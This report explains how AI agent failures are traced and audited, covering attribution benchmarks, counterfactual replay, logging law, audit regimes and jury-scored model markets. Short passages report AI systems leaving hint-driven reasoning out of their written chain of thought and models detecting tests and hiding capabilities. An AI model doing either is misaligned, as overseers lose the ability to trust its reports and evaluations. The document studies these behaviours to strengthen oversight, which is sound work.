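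The best accuracy was 53.5% for finding the right agent and 14.2% for finding the right step. The first figure comes from a method in which a model read the whole log at once, and the second from one in which it read a step at a time, although later papers often quote them together. The step result was only 2.6 percentage points better than random guessing, which would have scored 11.6% on the same average. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step fell to almost zero.

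The methods did better across many cases than on individual ones. On the logs from the one hand-built system in the dataset, all three methods matched the experts' findings about which agent caused the most failures. An office could use them to find which of its agents most needs fixing, but couldn't rely on them to tell a claimant what went wrong in her case.

Accuracy has since improved. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step on the same dataset. They trained a filter on successful runs, used it to select the 20% of steps that looked most unusual, and gave a language model only those steps and their neighbours.

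Results on other datasets vary widely. The method in *ReCast* (2026) found the right step 84% of the time on one dataset, but only 27% to 36% of the time on the two parts of another. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested general-purpose models on long software tasks. GPT-5.5 named the exact step 21.9% of the time and came within three steps 48.7% of the time. An auditor could still use an answer that close to decide where to start reading.

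Some high scores may also reflect the design of the tests. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports only how far a method beats a guess based on position.

### Testing a suspected cause

A more basic objection applies to all of these scores. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that nobody can tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it just by reading the transcript. If the agent also misspelled the woman's street, a reader might mark that as its first mistake, although the office would have refused her anyway. To find out whether a step caused the failure, somebody has to correct it and run the rest again.

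Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, studied failures by agents that fix software bugs. They took 47 failed runs by one agent, restarted it from many points in each run, and measured how often it went on to succeed. If the success rate drops from 60% before a step to 10% after it, that step did most to make the run fail. They then asked four AI judges to read the same runs and name the first mistake in each.

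The agent's chance of success had not fallen at 66% of the steps that the judges named, and only 7 of the judges' 188 answers identified the step with the largest fall. The two newest judges also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. The one human annotator marked a mistake in only one successful run. However, the researchers tested 10 human labels, and at 5 of them the chance of success had not fallen either.

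In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success fell over several steps rather than at a single one. Even with an average of 331 reruns per failure, the method could not reliably identify one decisive step. About a quarter of the runs the researchers tried were unusable because some commands gave different output when repeated. An office is unlikely to do 331 reruns for every appeal, but it might for a fault that affected thousands of claims.

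Canale and Soulis use fewer reruns, on tasks closer to those of a benefits office. Their agents handle refunds, cancellations and stock in a simulated online shop. A second model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action. The researchers restore the shop to its state before that step, carry out the new action, and let the original agent continue five times. They also replay the agent's original action five times as a placebo, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without any help.

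The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, though its lead over the others was too small to be reliable. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a successful repair does not necessarily identify the original cause. In the woman's case, changing "refuse" to "grant" at the last step would have got her the money but would not have fixed the fault in the search.

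### When two errors were each enough

Correcting one step at a time can miss the cause completely. Suppose the office uses three agents. One reads the documents and wrongly reports that the woman owns her home, another reports her namesake's earnings as hers, and a third decides the claim. Either error alone would have led to a refusal. If an auditor corrects only one, the office still refuses her because of the other, so testing each step separately would clear both agents.

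Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a method for such cases, designed mainly for groups of robots under the control of AI. It has three steps:

1. Check whether the intended effect of each command occurred and contributed to the outcome. If the third agent had refused the claim before the earnings report arrived, that report would drop out here, however wrong it was.
2. Find the smallest set of commands whose removal would have changed the outcome, if necessary while holding some other events as they actually were. Each command in the set gets the grade 1 / (number of commands removed + number of events held fixed).
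3. Replay the events without those commands. If the harm is no less likely, the method does not report them as a cause.

In the example, the auditor has to remove both reports to prevent the refusal and does not need to hold anything else fixed, so each report gets a grade of 1/2. If three errors had each been enough to cause the refusal, each would get 1/3. If the refusal had needed both errors, removing either one would have prevented it, and each would get a grade of 1. Because the grades need not add up to 1, they are not a suitable basis for dividing damages.

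Audita also checks whether each agent broke a duty that the operator had set in advance. It judges this separately from whether the agent contributed to the harm, and finds the agent culpable only if both are true. A failure to act, such as a supervisor not ordering a halt, can also count as a cause.

The method assumes that the operator can re-run the system exactly, that all influence between the agents passes through the recorded channel, and that nobody has stolen the keys the agents use to sign their messages. If the system uses a rented model, the replay gives only a statistical estimate. Du and Chen re-run cases one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because they found that batching can make a replay inexact even in modes designed to prevent this.

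### How well Audita performed

Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers answered, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. The researchers planted faults and measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones, with 0 as a perfect score. A language model reading the log had an average error of 0.589. Audita's error was 0.170 when it could see the correct answers to the problems and 0.159 when it couldn't. The best rival method, which spreads responsibility across the agents, had an error of 0.223.

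This comparison favours Audita because the "correct" grades came from the same theory of causation and the same duties that Audita uses. By that standard, 95% to 98% of the failures had joint causes, usually a solver that made an error and an aggregator that should have caught it, so a judge that can name only one culprit is bound to do badly. Without the information about duties, Audita's error rose to 0.408. In another test, changing only the duties altered who was culpable in about 70% of cases, so whoever writes the duties has a lot of control over who is blamed.

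A test on 300 simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible gives clearer evidence. Audita never named a culprit, but the language-model judges named one every time, even though their instructions allowed "none" as an answer. An auditor who asks a chatbot who was at fault is therefore likely to get a name even when nobody was.

On the Who&When logs, which nobody can re-run, Audita's advantage disappeared. A reduced version that only read the logs found the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly below the ordinary judges' 41% to 51%. So far, all the evidence for the full method comes from simulations. Its computing time doubles with each additional suspected command, and it can handle at most about eight in one second.

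The second assumption is probably the hardest for an office to meet. Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the recorded channel. Audita then missed part of the responsibility but attributed none of it wrongly. If a caseworker in the benefits office told a colleague over lunch to be stricter with a certain kind of claim, the conversation would leave no record for the method to use.

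### What the model's own reasoning can add

Finding the cause does not explain why the document agent decided that the woman owned her home. If the office kept the text the model wrote before answering, an auditor can read it, but would still have to judge how far to trust it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have found a plausible argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had changed it.

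METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied later that year in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that a model can use such a simple hint without writing anything down. When METR made the hints so complicated that models had to work through them, the written reasoning almost always showed them doing so. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

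For the benefits office, this suggests that written reasoning is a fairly good guide to a long calculation of income, because the model can hardly do one without writing it out. But it is a poor guide to whether a foreign-sounding name influenced the model, because that could happen without leaving any trace in the text. The office can test for this by running the claim many times with the original name and many times with a different one. If the share of refusals changes, the name influenced the decisions, even if the written reasoning doesn't mention it.

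### When the log is missing

People copy an agent's output into emails and reports without the log. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a way to recover some of the log's information from the text itself, which they call implicit execution tracing. Each agent has a secret key that makes it slightly favour certain words over others. Readers don't notice the pattern, but an auditor who holds the keys can look for it and estimate which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

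They then used tracing to look for the agent at fault in the Who&When logs, with a model that read the whole log at once. Tracing made almost no difference on intact logs, where accuracy was 54.2% with it and 54.3% without it. When they removed the agents' names, accuracy fell to 24.5% with tracing and 4.2% without it.

The method works only if the operator built it in beforehand and the agents cooperate. Heavy rewriting gradually destroys the signal. The method recovers very little of what a log contains. An auditor might learn from the woman's refusal letter which agent wrote the paragraph about her income, but not whose earnings that agent had fetched. Nian and colleagues accept that this kind of recovery cannot establish whether an agent followed the rules or repair a log after tampering.

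### A record that reached a jury

Sometimes the record exists but the people who need it can't get it. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, which went to trial in Miami in 2025, the plaintiffs took years to obtain data about a crash. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator.

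According to the news site Electrek's 2025 account of the trial record, the car sent a file of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data. Their forensic expert later examined the car's Autopilot computer and found proof of the upload, and Tesla then located the file. The recovered data showed that Autopilot was in use in an area the car's map data marked as restricted for automatic steering, and that the car had not warned the driver to take over. Tesla denied hiding the file on purpose.

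In August 2025 the jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. A jury's shares of responsibility must total 100%, unlike Audita's grades. If an independent body had held a hash of the upload, the plaintiffs could have proved much earlier that the file existed, but they would still have needed Tesla to hand it over.

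### What a model market leaves behind

A model market also produces records. In the benefits office, these would include every model's answer on every claim, the jurors' answers on the 1,000 claims they checked, and each model's weight. Anyone with these records can check the weights by repeating the scoring, which is easier than replaying a language model because it is ordinary arithmetic.

The records also show how much each model contributed to a particular refusal. Suppose twelve models have equal weight, a refusal needs at least seven votes, and nine models voted to refuse the woman. Three of the nine would have had to change their votes to prevent the refusal, so Audita's formula gives each of the nine a grade of 1/3. If only seven had voted to refuse, each would get a grade of 1.

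But the woman still would not know why any of the nine refused her. Each may have misread her rent agreement in its own way, or the office may have sent all twelve models the same wrong earnings, which made her appear to earn too much, and the three that voted for her missed this. The votes would be the same in both cases. If the jurors happened to check her claim, they might find that the refusal was wrong, but the office would still need a log to trace the error.

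## Who examines the records: auditors, access and legal duties

The log of the March refusal can't help the woman until somebody reads it. That person needs permission to see the entries, enough skill to notice that the earnings belong to someone else, and no reason to keep quiet about it. The office's own staff usually have the permission and the skill, but their employer may prefer that they say nothing. Outsiders are freer to speak, but they first need access to the log.

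An internal auditor can normally read everything, including the encrypted content that the office stores separately from the log. She may also know the office well enough to suspect that an old payment program bypasses the recorder. But the managers who set her budget may also have waived the test on common names.

An outside firm hired by the office sees only what its contract allows, perhaps for a few weeks and only on the premises, and hopes to be hired again next year. A government auditor, such as a national audit body, does not depend on the office for income and can often demand documents by law. But it must know what to ask for, and it may have no staff who can read an agent's log.

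### Europe's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including deciding who qualifies for public benefits. If the benefits office were in the EU, three articles of the Act would govern its log.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people spot risks or major changes to the system, follow its performance after release, and supervise its operation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified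 the result.

The maker of a benefits agent has to work out from the general purposes in Article 12 which fields to log. A log with no approval field might comply, although nobody could use it to check whether caseworkers had approved the refusals. Article 12 also does not require hashes or any other protection against tampering.

Article 19 requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (here, the benefits office).

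An office that kept its logs for the minimum six months could lawfully delete March's incorrect earnings entry in September, before a tribunal heard the woman's case. However, the period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months would be hard to justify if claimants have a year to appeal.

The words "under its control" leave another gap. If a supplier runs the agent on its own servers, the supplier, not the office, has to keep those logs. The tax authority's list of searches, which an auditor would want for comparison, may fall under neither duty. Even organisations that hold their logs may be unable to use them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

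None of the three articles gives the woman a right to read the log. The office must tell her that AI helped decide her claim, and data protection law lets her request her own personal data. The office might still withhold the search result, because the earnings in it are somebody else's.

### Why the European duties have not started

As of December 2026, no operator has to comply with these three articles. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, the duties start on 2 August 2028. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the delay covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain all three articles. Guides written before July, including IAPP's, still give the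 August 2026 date, and some papers from 2026 treat the duties as already in force.

The benefits office might have even longer to comply. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities, and the original Act gave existing systems of that kind until August 2030.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's official text, states in its opening that late technical standards and late preparations by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected. For example, neither of the two logging standards that Smith described in June was final. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, and maps its requirements to the Act.

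The European standard will probably matter more to a company's lawyers because, once the EU has formally recognised it, authorities will presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act it covers. According to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, the draft explains how to use a risk analysis to choose which events to log. It also covers the events that deployers need for monitoring and the information that providers must put in the instructions for use. If the standard leaves out approvals, many providers probably will too.

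### Illinois requires outside audits

A duty to keep logs does not by itself require that an outsider read them. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. The law applies only to the small group of companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a "frontier model", meaning one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must have an audit every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

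These audits cover the catastrophic risks of a model helping to make a weapon, committing a serious crime without human supervision or escaping control. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Each developer writes and publishes a framework for managing such risks, and the auditor examines whether the developer has followed it and met the law's other requirements. The developer of the benefits office's model could therefore pass every audit while the office went on refusing people because of earnings that belonged to others with the same name.

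Under the May 2026 version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before the governor signed it, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. State officials also get the redacted version, so the auditor the company hires sees more than the government that enforces the law. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward, so a court could order it to hand over the missing passages.

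Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered and a trivial sum for the largest developers.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

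Illinois, New York and California all require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. The three laws are very similar apart from Illinois's audits (DLA Piper, 2026), but their reporting deadlines differ. Illinois allows 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). New York will also allow 72 hours when its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since January 2026, California has required reports within 15 days.

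In the May text of the Illinois law, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. A developer with poor logs may take months to reach that point and still meet the deadline. The public will not see the individual reports, since the law exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. From 2029, officials must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

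### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to bring in external auditors well before Illinois requires it. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company sets up controls to monitor its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor assesses them, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

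At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January and will "aim" to have the board committee meet that month.

The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding. It doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to test, so two companies could both report a clean audit after very different examinations.

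### When the client chooses the auditor

If the benefits office hires its own auditor, it will tend to choose a firm known for finishing quickly over one known for finding problems, even if nobody offers a bribe. The firm that loses the work will learn to be less thorough.

The Illinois bill deals with part of the problem. It prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer from making the fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose another the following year. A candid report can therefore lose the auditor future work worth far more than the fee for that report.

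Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effects of changing this arrangement. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends the readings to the regulator.

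Gujarat's existing safeguards looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

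The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random to follow new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
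4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to some of the plants that were under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

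| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' dust readings just below the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, while the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors seem to have preferred figures just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), which were legal but not so low that they looked suspicious.

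Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the scheme.

Six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The worst polluters probably cut back because accurate reports exposed them to serious penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of its actions against those at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its actions against those only slightly over it.

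### Applying the Gujarat rules to AI

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, because an auditor whose work nobody checks can pocket the extra money. They also warn that the engineers might have colluded with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer than two years.

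For the benefits office, all four rules look practical. A national audit body could draw an auditor from a list, pay it from a fund that every such office contributes to, and have a second team re-examine one in five of the claims it reviewed. Rechecking a log is in one way easier than rechecking a chimney, because a plant's emissions can change in the ten days between two visits, while a log whose root somebody else holds will be the same for both readers. So if two auditors disagree about whether the earnings in the woman's claim were her own, one of them is wrong.

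Frontier developers are harder to audit this way. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment as the auditors, but no instrument measures whether a company's safeguards against weapons misuse are adequate, and two honest experts may disagree about it. Paying auditors for agreeing with the recheck could therefore encourage them to guess what the second team will think. A sensible compromise would be to base the bonus only on rechecks of factual findings, such as whether the company ran a test it claims to have run.

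The supply of auditors is another difficulty. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all with certified teams. Far fewer organisations have the skill to examine a frontier model, and some of them already work for the developers. Random assignment would achieve little with only three firms on the list. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, and that time would be wasted if assignments changed every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields such as financial auditing for this reason, and longer assignments would make sense for AI audits too.

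Neither Illinois nor the White House accord provides for random assignment, central payment or rechecks. The penalties in Illinois are also much milder than cutting off a factory's electricity.

### What audits of AI have delivered so far

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, when it began to enforce Local Law 144. When software plays a large part in choosing whom to hire or promote, an employer may use it only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor works out what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group the software selects, then divides each share by that of the group selected most often. If the software picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum, so employers can keep using software with a poor result.

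Employers have published few of these audits. Soon after enforcement began, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because employers judge for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part for the law to apply, and outsiders can't see how they decided. Audits were also missing in Gujarat, where about three in ten plants filed none in a given year.

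Enforcement has also been weak, and outsiders did not know how poorly the law was working until a state audit. In December 2025 the New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

The EU's Digital Services Act has led to much longer audits. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users a month in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year, and the first reports appeared in late 2024. The auditor gives an opinion on each of the platform's duties, such as assessing the risks of its recommendation algorithms. If an opinion is negative, the platform has a month to explain what it will change, or why it will not. Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as part of the same move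 from companies reporting on themselves to outsiders checking those reports.

That is an improvement on New York City's law, because platforms must at least respond to a negative finding. But the platforms choose and pay their auditors. No second team repeats a random share of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, so nobody can tell how many favourable opinions are accurate.

The audits in both places also examine systems or procedures as a whole, so an applicant rejected because hiring software misread her CV would learn nothing about her own case from a table of ratios.

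### Proposals for deeper audits

Several groups want audits of frontier developers to go further. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), whose research priorities were drawn up with help from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, write that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. They argue that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. They want independent third parties to have secure access for testing, partly because some models can now detect when they are being tested and may hide their capabilities. They also note that developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so even company staff may struggle to verify the supervision. An auditor who reads only the AI supervisor's reports would have the same difficulty.

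AVERI, a non-profit institute that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor examines a system for a limited time and trusts much of what the company provides. At the highest, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Publishing the level would help readers interpret a clean audit, but the White House accord doesn't provide for this.

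Cost is one objection to such audits. Illinois addresses this by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that the benefits of good audits can exceed their cost. Duflo and colleagues estimated a cost of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, where the main benefit would be preventing accidents.

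Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets, either through carelessness or because a rival or foreign government breaks into the auditor's computers. Reading documents on the company's premises, as Illinois allows, reduces this danger but slows the work, and an auditor who isn't allowed to copy a log can't easily use software to look for patterns in it. Selective disclosure, which the Flight Recorder offers, would let an auditor choose entries at random and receive the keys to only those entries. The auditor would have to choose them, because the company could avoid embarrassing ones.

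The objection that audits become box-ticking is harder to answer. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own framework will approve a weak framework if the developer followed it. Supporters can reply that the Illinois auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and explain any material departure from the law. Those duties may catch a company that ignores its own rules, but they don't improve the rules. Auditors in Gujarat compared each reading with a limit the government had set. Until someone other than the developer sets the limits for frontier models, an audit can establish that a company followed its own rules, but not that those rules are strict enough.

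## How a model market answers to a jury's spot checks

An auditor judges a system against an existing standard. In distilled human judgement, Buterin's version of a model market, the only standard is a jury's answers to a few of the questions that the models answer.

### From a few answers to all of them

For Deep Funding, the early trial with open-source projects, the procedure has six steps:

1. The organisers list every question. The original plan for Deep Funding covered about 4,300 repositories (a repository is the online store for a project's code). For each project, the question was how much of the credit belonged to each of the other projects whose code it uses.
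2. Jurors answer a few of the questions. Each juror sees two projects and says which deserves more credit, and how many times more. This is easier than dividing 100% among dozens of projects, as kronosapiens (2025), in *Deepfunding Jury Analysis*, points out.
3. Competitors submit lists that answer every question, without knowing which ones the jury will check.
4. A program scores each list against the jury's answers.
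5. The program finds the weighted mix of lists that fits the jury's answers best. The mix then supplies the answer to every question, including those that no juror saw.
6. Competitors share the prize money in proportion to the weight of their lists in the mix.

The method works only if the selection in the third step stays secret. If the developers competing in the benefits office knew which 1,000 claims the jurors would decide, they could get those right and answer the other 999,000 at random.

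### Scoring the lists

Suppose a juror says that project B deserves 4 times as much as project A. A list gives A the share a and B the share b. Its penalty is

(ln(b / a) − ln 4)²,

where ln is the natural logarithm. One competitor's list gives A 0.2 of the fund and B 0.4, so B gets only twice as much. The penalty is (ln 2 − ln 4)², or about 0.48. Another competitor gives A 0.1 and B 0.5, so B gets five times as much, and the penalty is (ln 5 − ln 4)², or about 0.05.

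| | Share for A | Share for B | B divided by A | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.48 |
| List 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 20% of list 1 and 80% of list 2 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 4 | 0 |

The mix in the last row matches the juror exactly, so the first competitor gets 20% of the prize money and the second gets 80%.

Taking logarithms makes the penalty the same for overestimates and underestimates by the same factor. For example, a list gets the same penalty whether it puts B's advantage at twice the juror's figure or at half of it. Squaring makes the penalty for one big error larger than the penalty for several small ones.

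The perfect match in the example was guaranteed, because one list put the ratio below 4 and the other put it above, so some mix of the two had to give 4. Suppose a second juror compares the same projects and says that B deserves 3 times as much as A. No mix can satisfy both jurors. The best compromise takes 34% of list 1 and 66% of list 2, which gives B about 3.46 times as much as A. Adding the second juror's answer moves 14% of the prize money from one competitor to the other.

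The benefits office would need a slightly different rule, because jurors either grant or refuse a claim. Each model could estimate the probability that the jurors would grant it, and the penalty could be the square of the difference between that estimate and the outcome, counted as 1 if they grant the claim and 0 if they refuse. A model that estimates 0.9 would get a penalty of 0.01 if the jurors grant the claim and 0.81 if they refuse.

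### Copied lists and paid challenges

Anyone can enter an open contest under several names. Suppose the second competitor submits list 2 under ten names. The best mix still gives list 2 a total weight of 80%, however the program divides that weight among the ten copies, so the competitor earns no more than before.

This does not hold in a contest that gives prizes to the highest-ranked entries, where ten slightly different lists are ten chances to win. Proportional rewards also don't protect a competitor from a rival who copies her list and takes part of her 80%, so the organisers have to keep the lists secret until the deadline. The rules of one later contest, given in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, let competitors wait until entries had closed to describe their methods, so that nobody could copy them.

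Buterin wanted anyone to be able to trigger a spot check. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta propose in *Deep Funding* that anyone who thinks a project's share is wrong may pay for a jury to check it. They expect this to happen rarely, because the possibility of a check should discourage people from manipulating the shares.

Small errors would go uncorrected, however. If a $350,000 fund gives a project a tenth of a percentage point too little, the project loses $350, and it won't pay $500 for a jury to correct the error. In the benefits office, a woman who has just lost her income might not challenge the refusal if there were even a $50 fee. The office could waive the fee for claimants, or refund it to those who win.

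### Betting on what the jury would say

Yeung and colleagues replace the contest with a prediction market. Anyone can exchange $1 for a set of tokens, one for each project. After the jury has decided, each token pays its project's share of the dollar, so a full set always pays $1. If a token sells for 3 cents and a trader expects the jury to give that project 5%, she buys the token and pushes its price up. The fund uses the final prices as the projects' shares.

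Some bets pay out only if the jury judges the question. For example, the question may be a project's originality, meaning the share of the credit it should keep instead of passing on to the projects whose code it uses. Suppose ten projects have originality markets and the jury will judge two of the projects. For $1, a trader gets ten tokens, one for each project. The tokens for the two judged projects will pay 50 cents each, and the other eight will pay nothing. She can split each token into an "UP" and a "DOWN" part. If the jury puts a project's originality at 80%, UP pays 40 of the 50 cents and DOWN pays 10. She doesn't know which two projects the jury will pick, so she has a reason to get all ten prices right.

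Yeung and colleagues see several advantages in a market over a contest. Traders can bet only on the projects they know about, and the organisers can run the market repeatedly with little work. A trader gains nothing by entering under several names, because her influence depends on how much money she bets.

They also expect the market to filter out noise in the jurors' answers. If the organisers keep the jurors' names secret, traders can't predict any one juror's quirks, so they do best by estimating what each project is really worth. This works for quirks that vary from juror to juror. But if most of the people who might serve overrate famous projects, a trader can predict that without knowing any names, and will make money by overrating famous projects too.

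Another difficulty is that the calculation for originality assumes the jury picks projects at random, while the design sends projects to the jury when prices swing or somebody pays. Suppose people pay mainly to challenge projects they think are overpriced. The bets then pay out mainly on projects the jury marks down. Traders will allow for this, and prices will settle below the rating a jury would give the average project.

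The market is closely related to futarchy, a system of government that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000. Under futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets estimate how high it would be with and without a proposed policy. The government adopts the policy if the estimate is higher with it than without it. Bets about what would happen under a policy count only if the government adopts it, much as bets on originality count only if the jury judges the project.

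In both systems, people set the goal, and traders with money at stake work out what serves it. But futarchy settles its bets by measuring what happened later, so a trader who is right can profit even if every expert disagrees with her. Deep Funding settles them by the jury's opinion, so a trader who knows that the jury is wrong about a project still has to bet on the jury's answer.

### The pilot

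By late 2025, the Deep Funding pilot had narrowed from 4,300 repositories to 45. Between 40 and 51 jurors had made about 600 to 700 comparisons (published counts differ), and the organisers used these comparisons to judge a contest with 30 entries and to settle a prediction market.

The contest departed from Buterin's design by not using the weighted mix to divide the money. According to Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding*, the page through which people can send money to the 45 projects, the shares come from the winning model. The pilot therefore provides no evidence on how well mixing works.

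The Ethereum Deep Funding contest provides evidence on overfitting, which happens when a model fits the answers it has seen so closely that it does badly on new ones. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, duemelin describes fitting the 45 shares directly to 374 of the jury's comparisons and ignoring everything else known about the projects, believing that other data would only add noise. Another entrant in that thread built a more complex model that reached the provisional top ten but scored nothing on the answers the organisers had held back. A third team joined five hours before the deadline, fitted a simple formula to all the published answers, including those meant for testing, and briefly took first place. The team knew it had overfitted and was surprised that nobody else had tried this.

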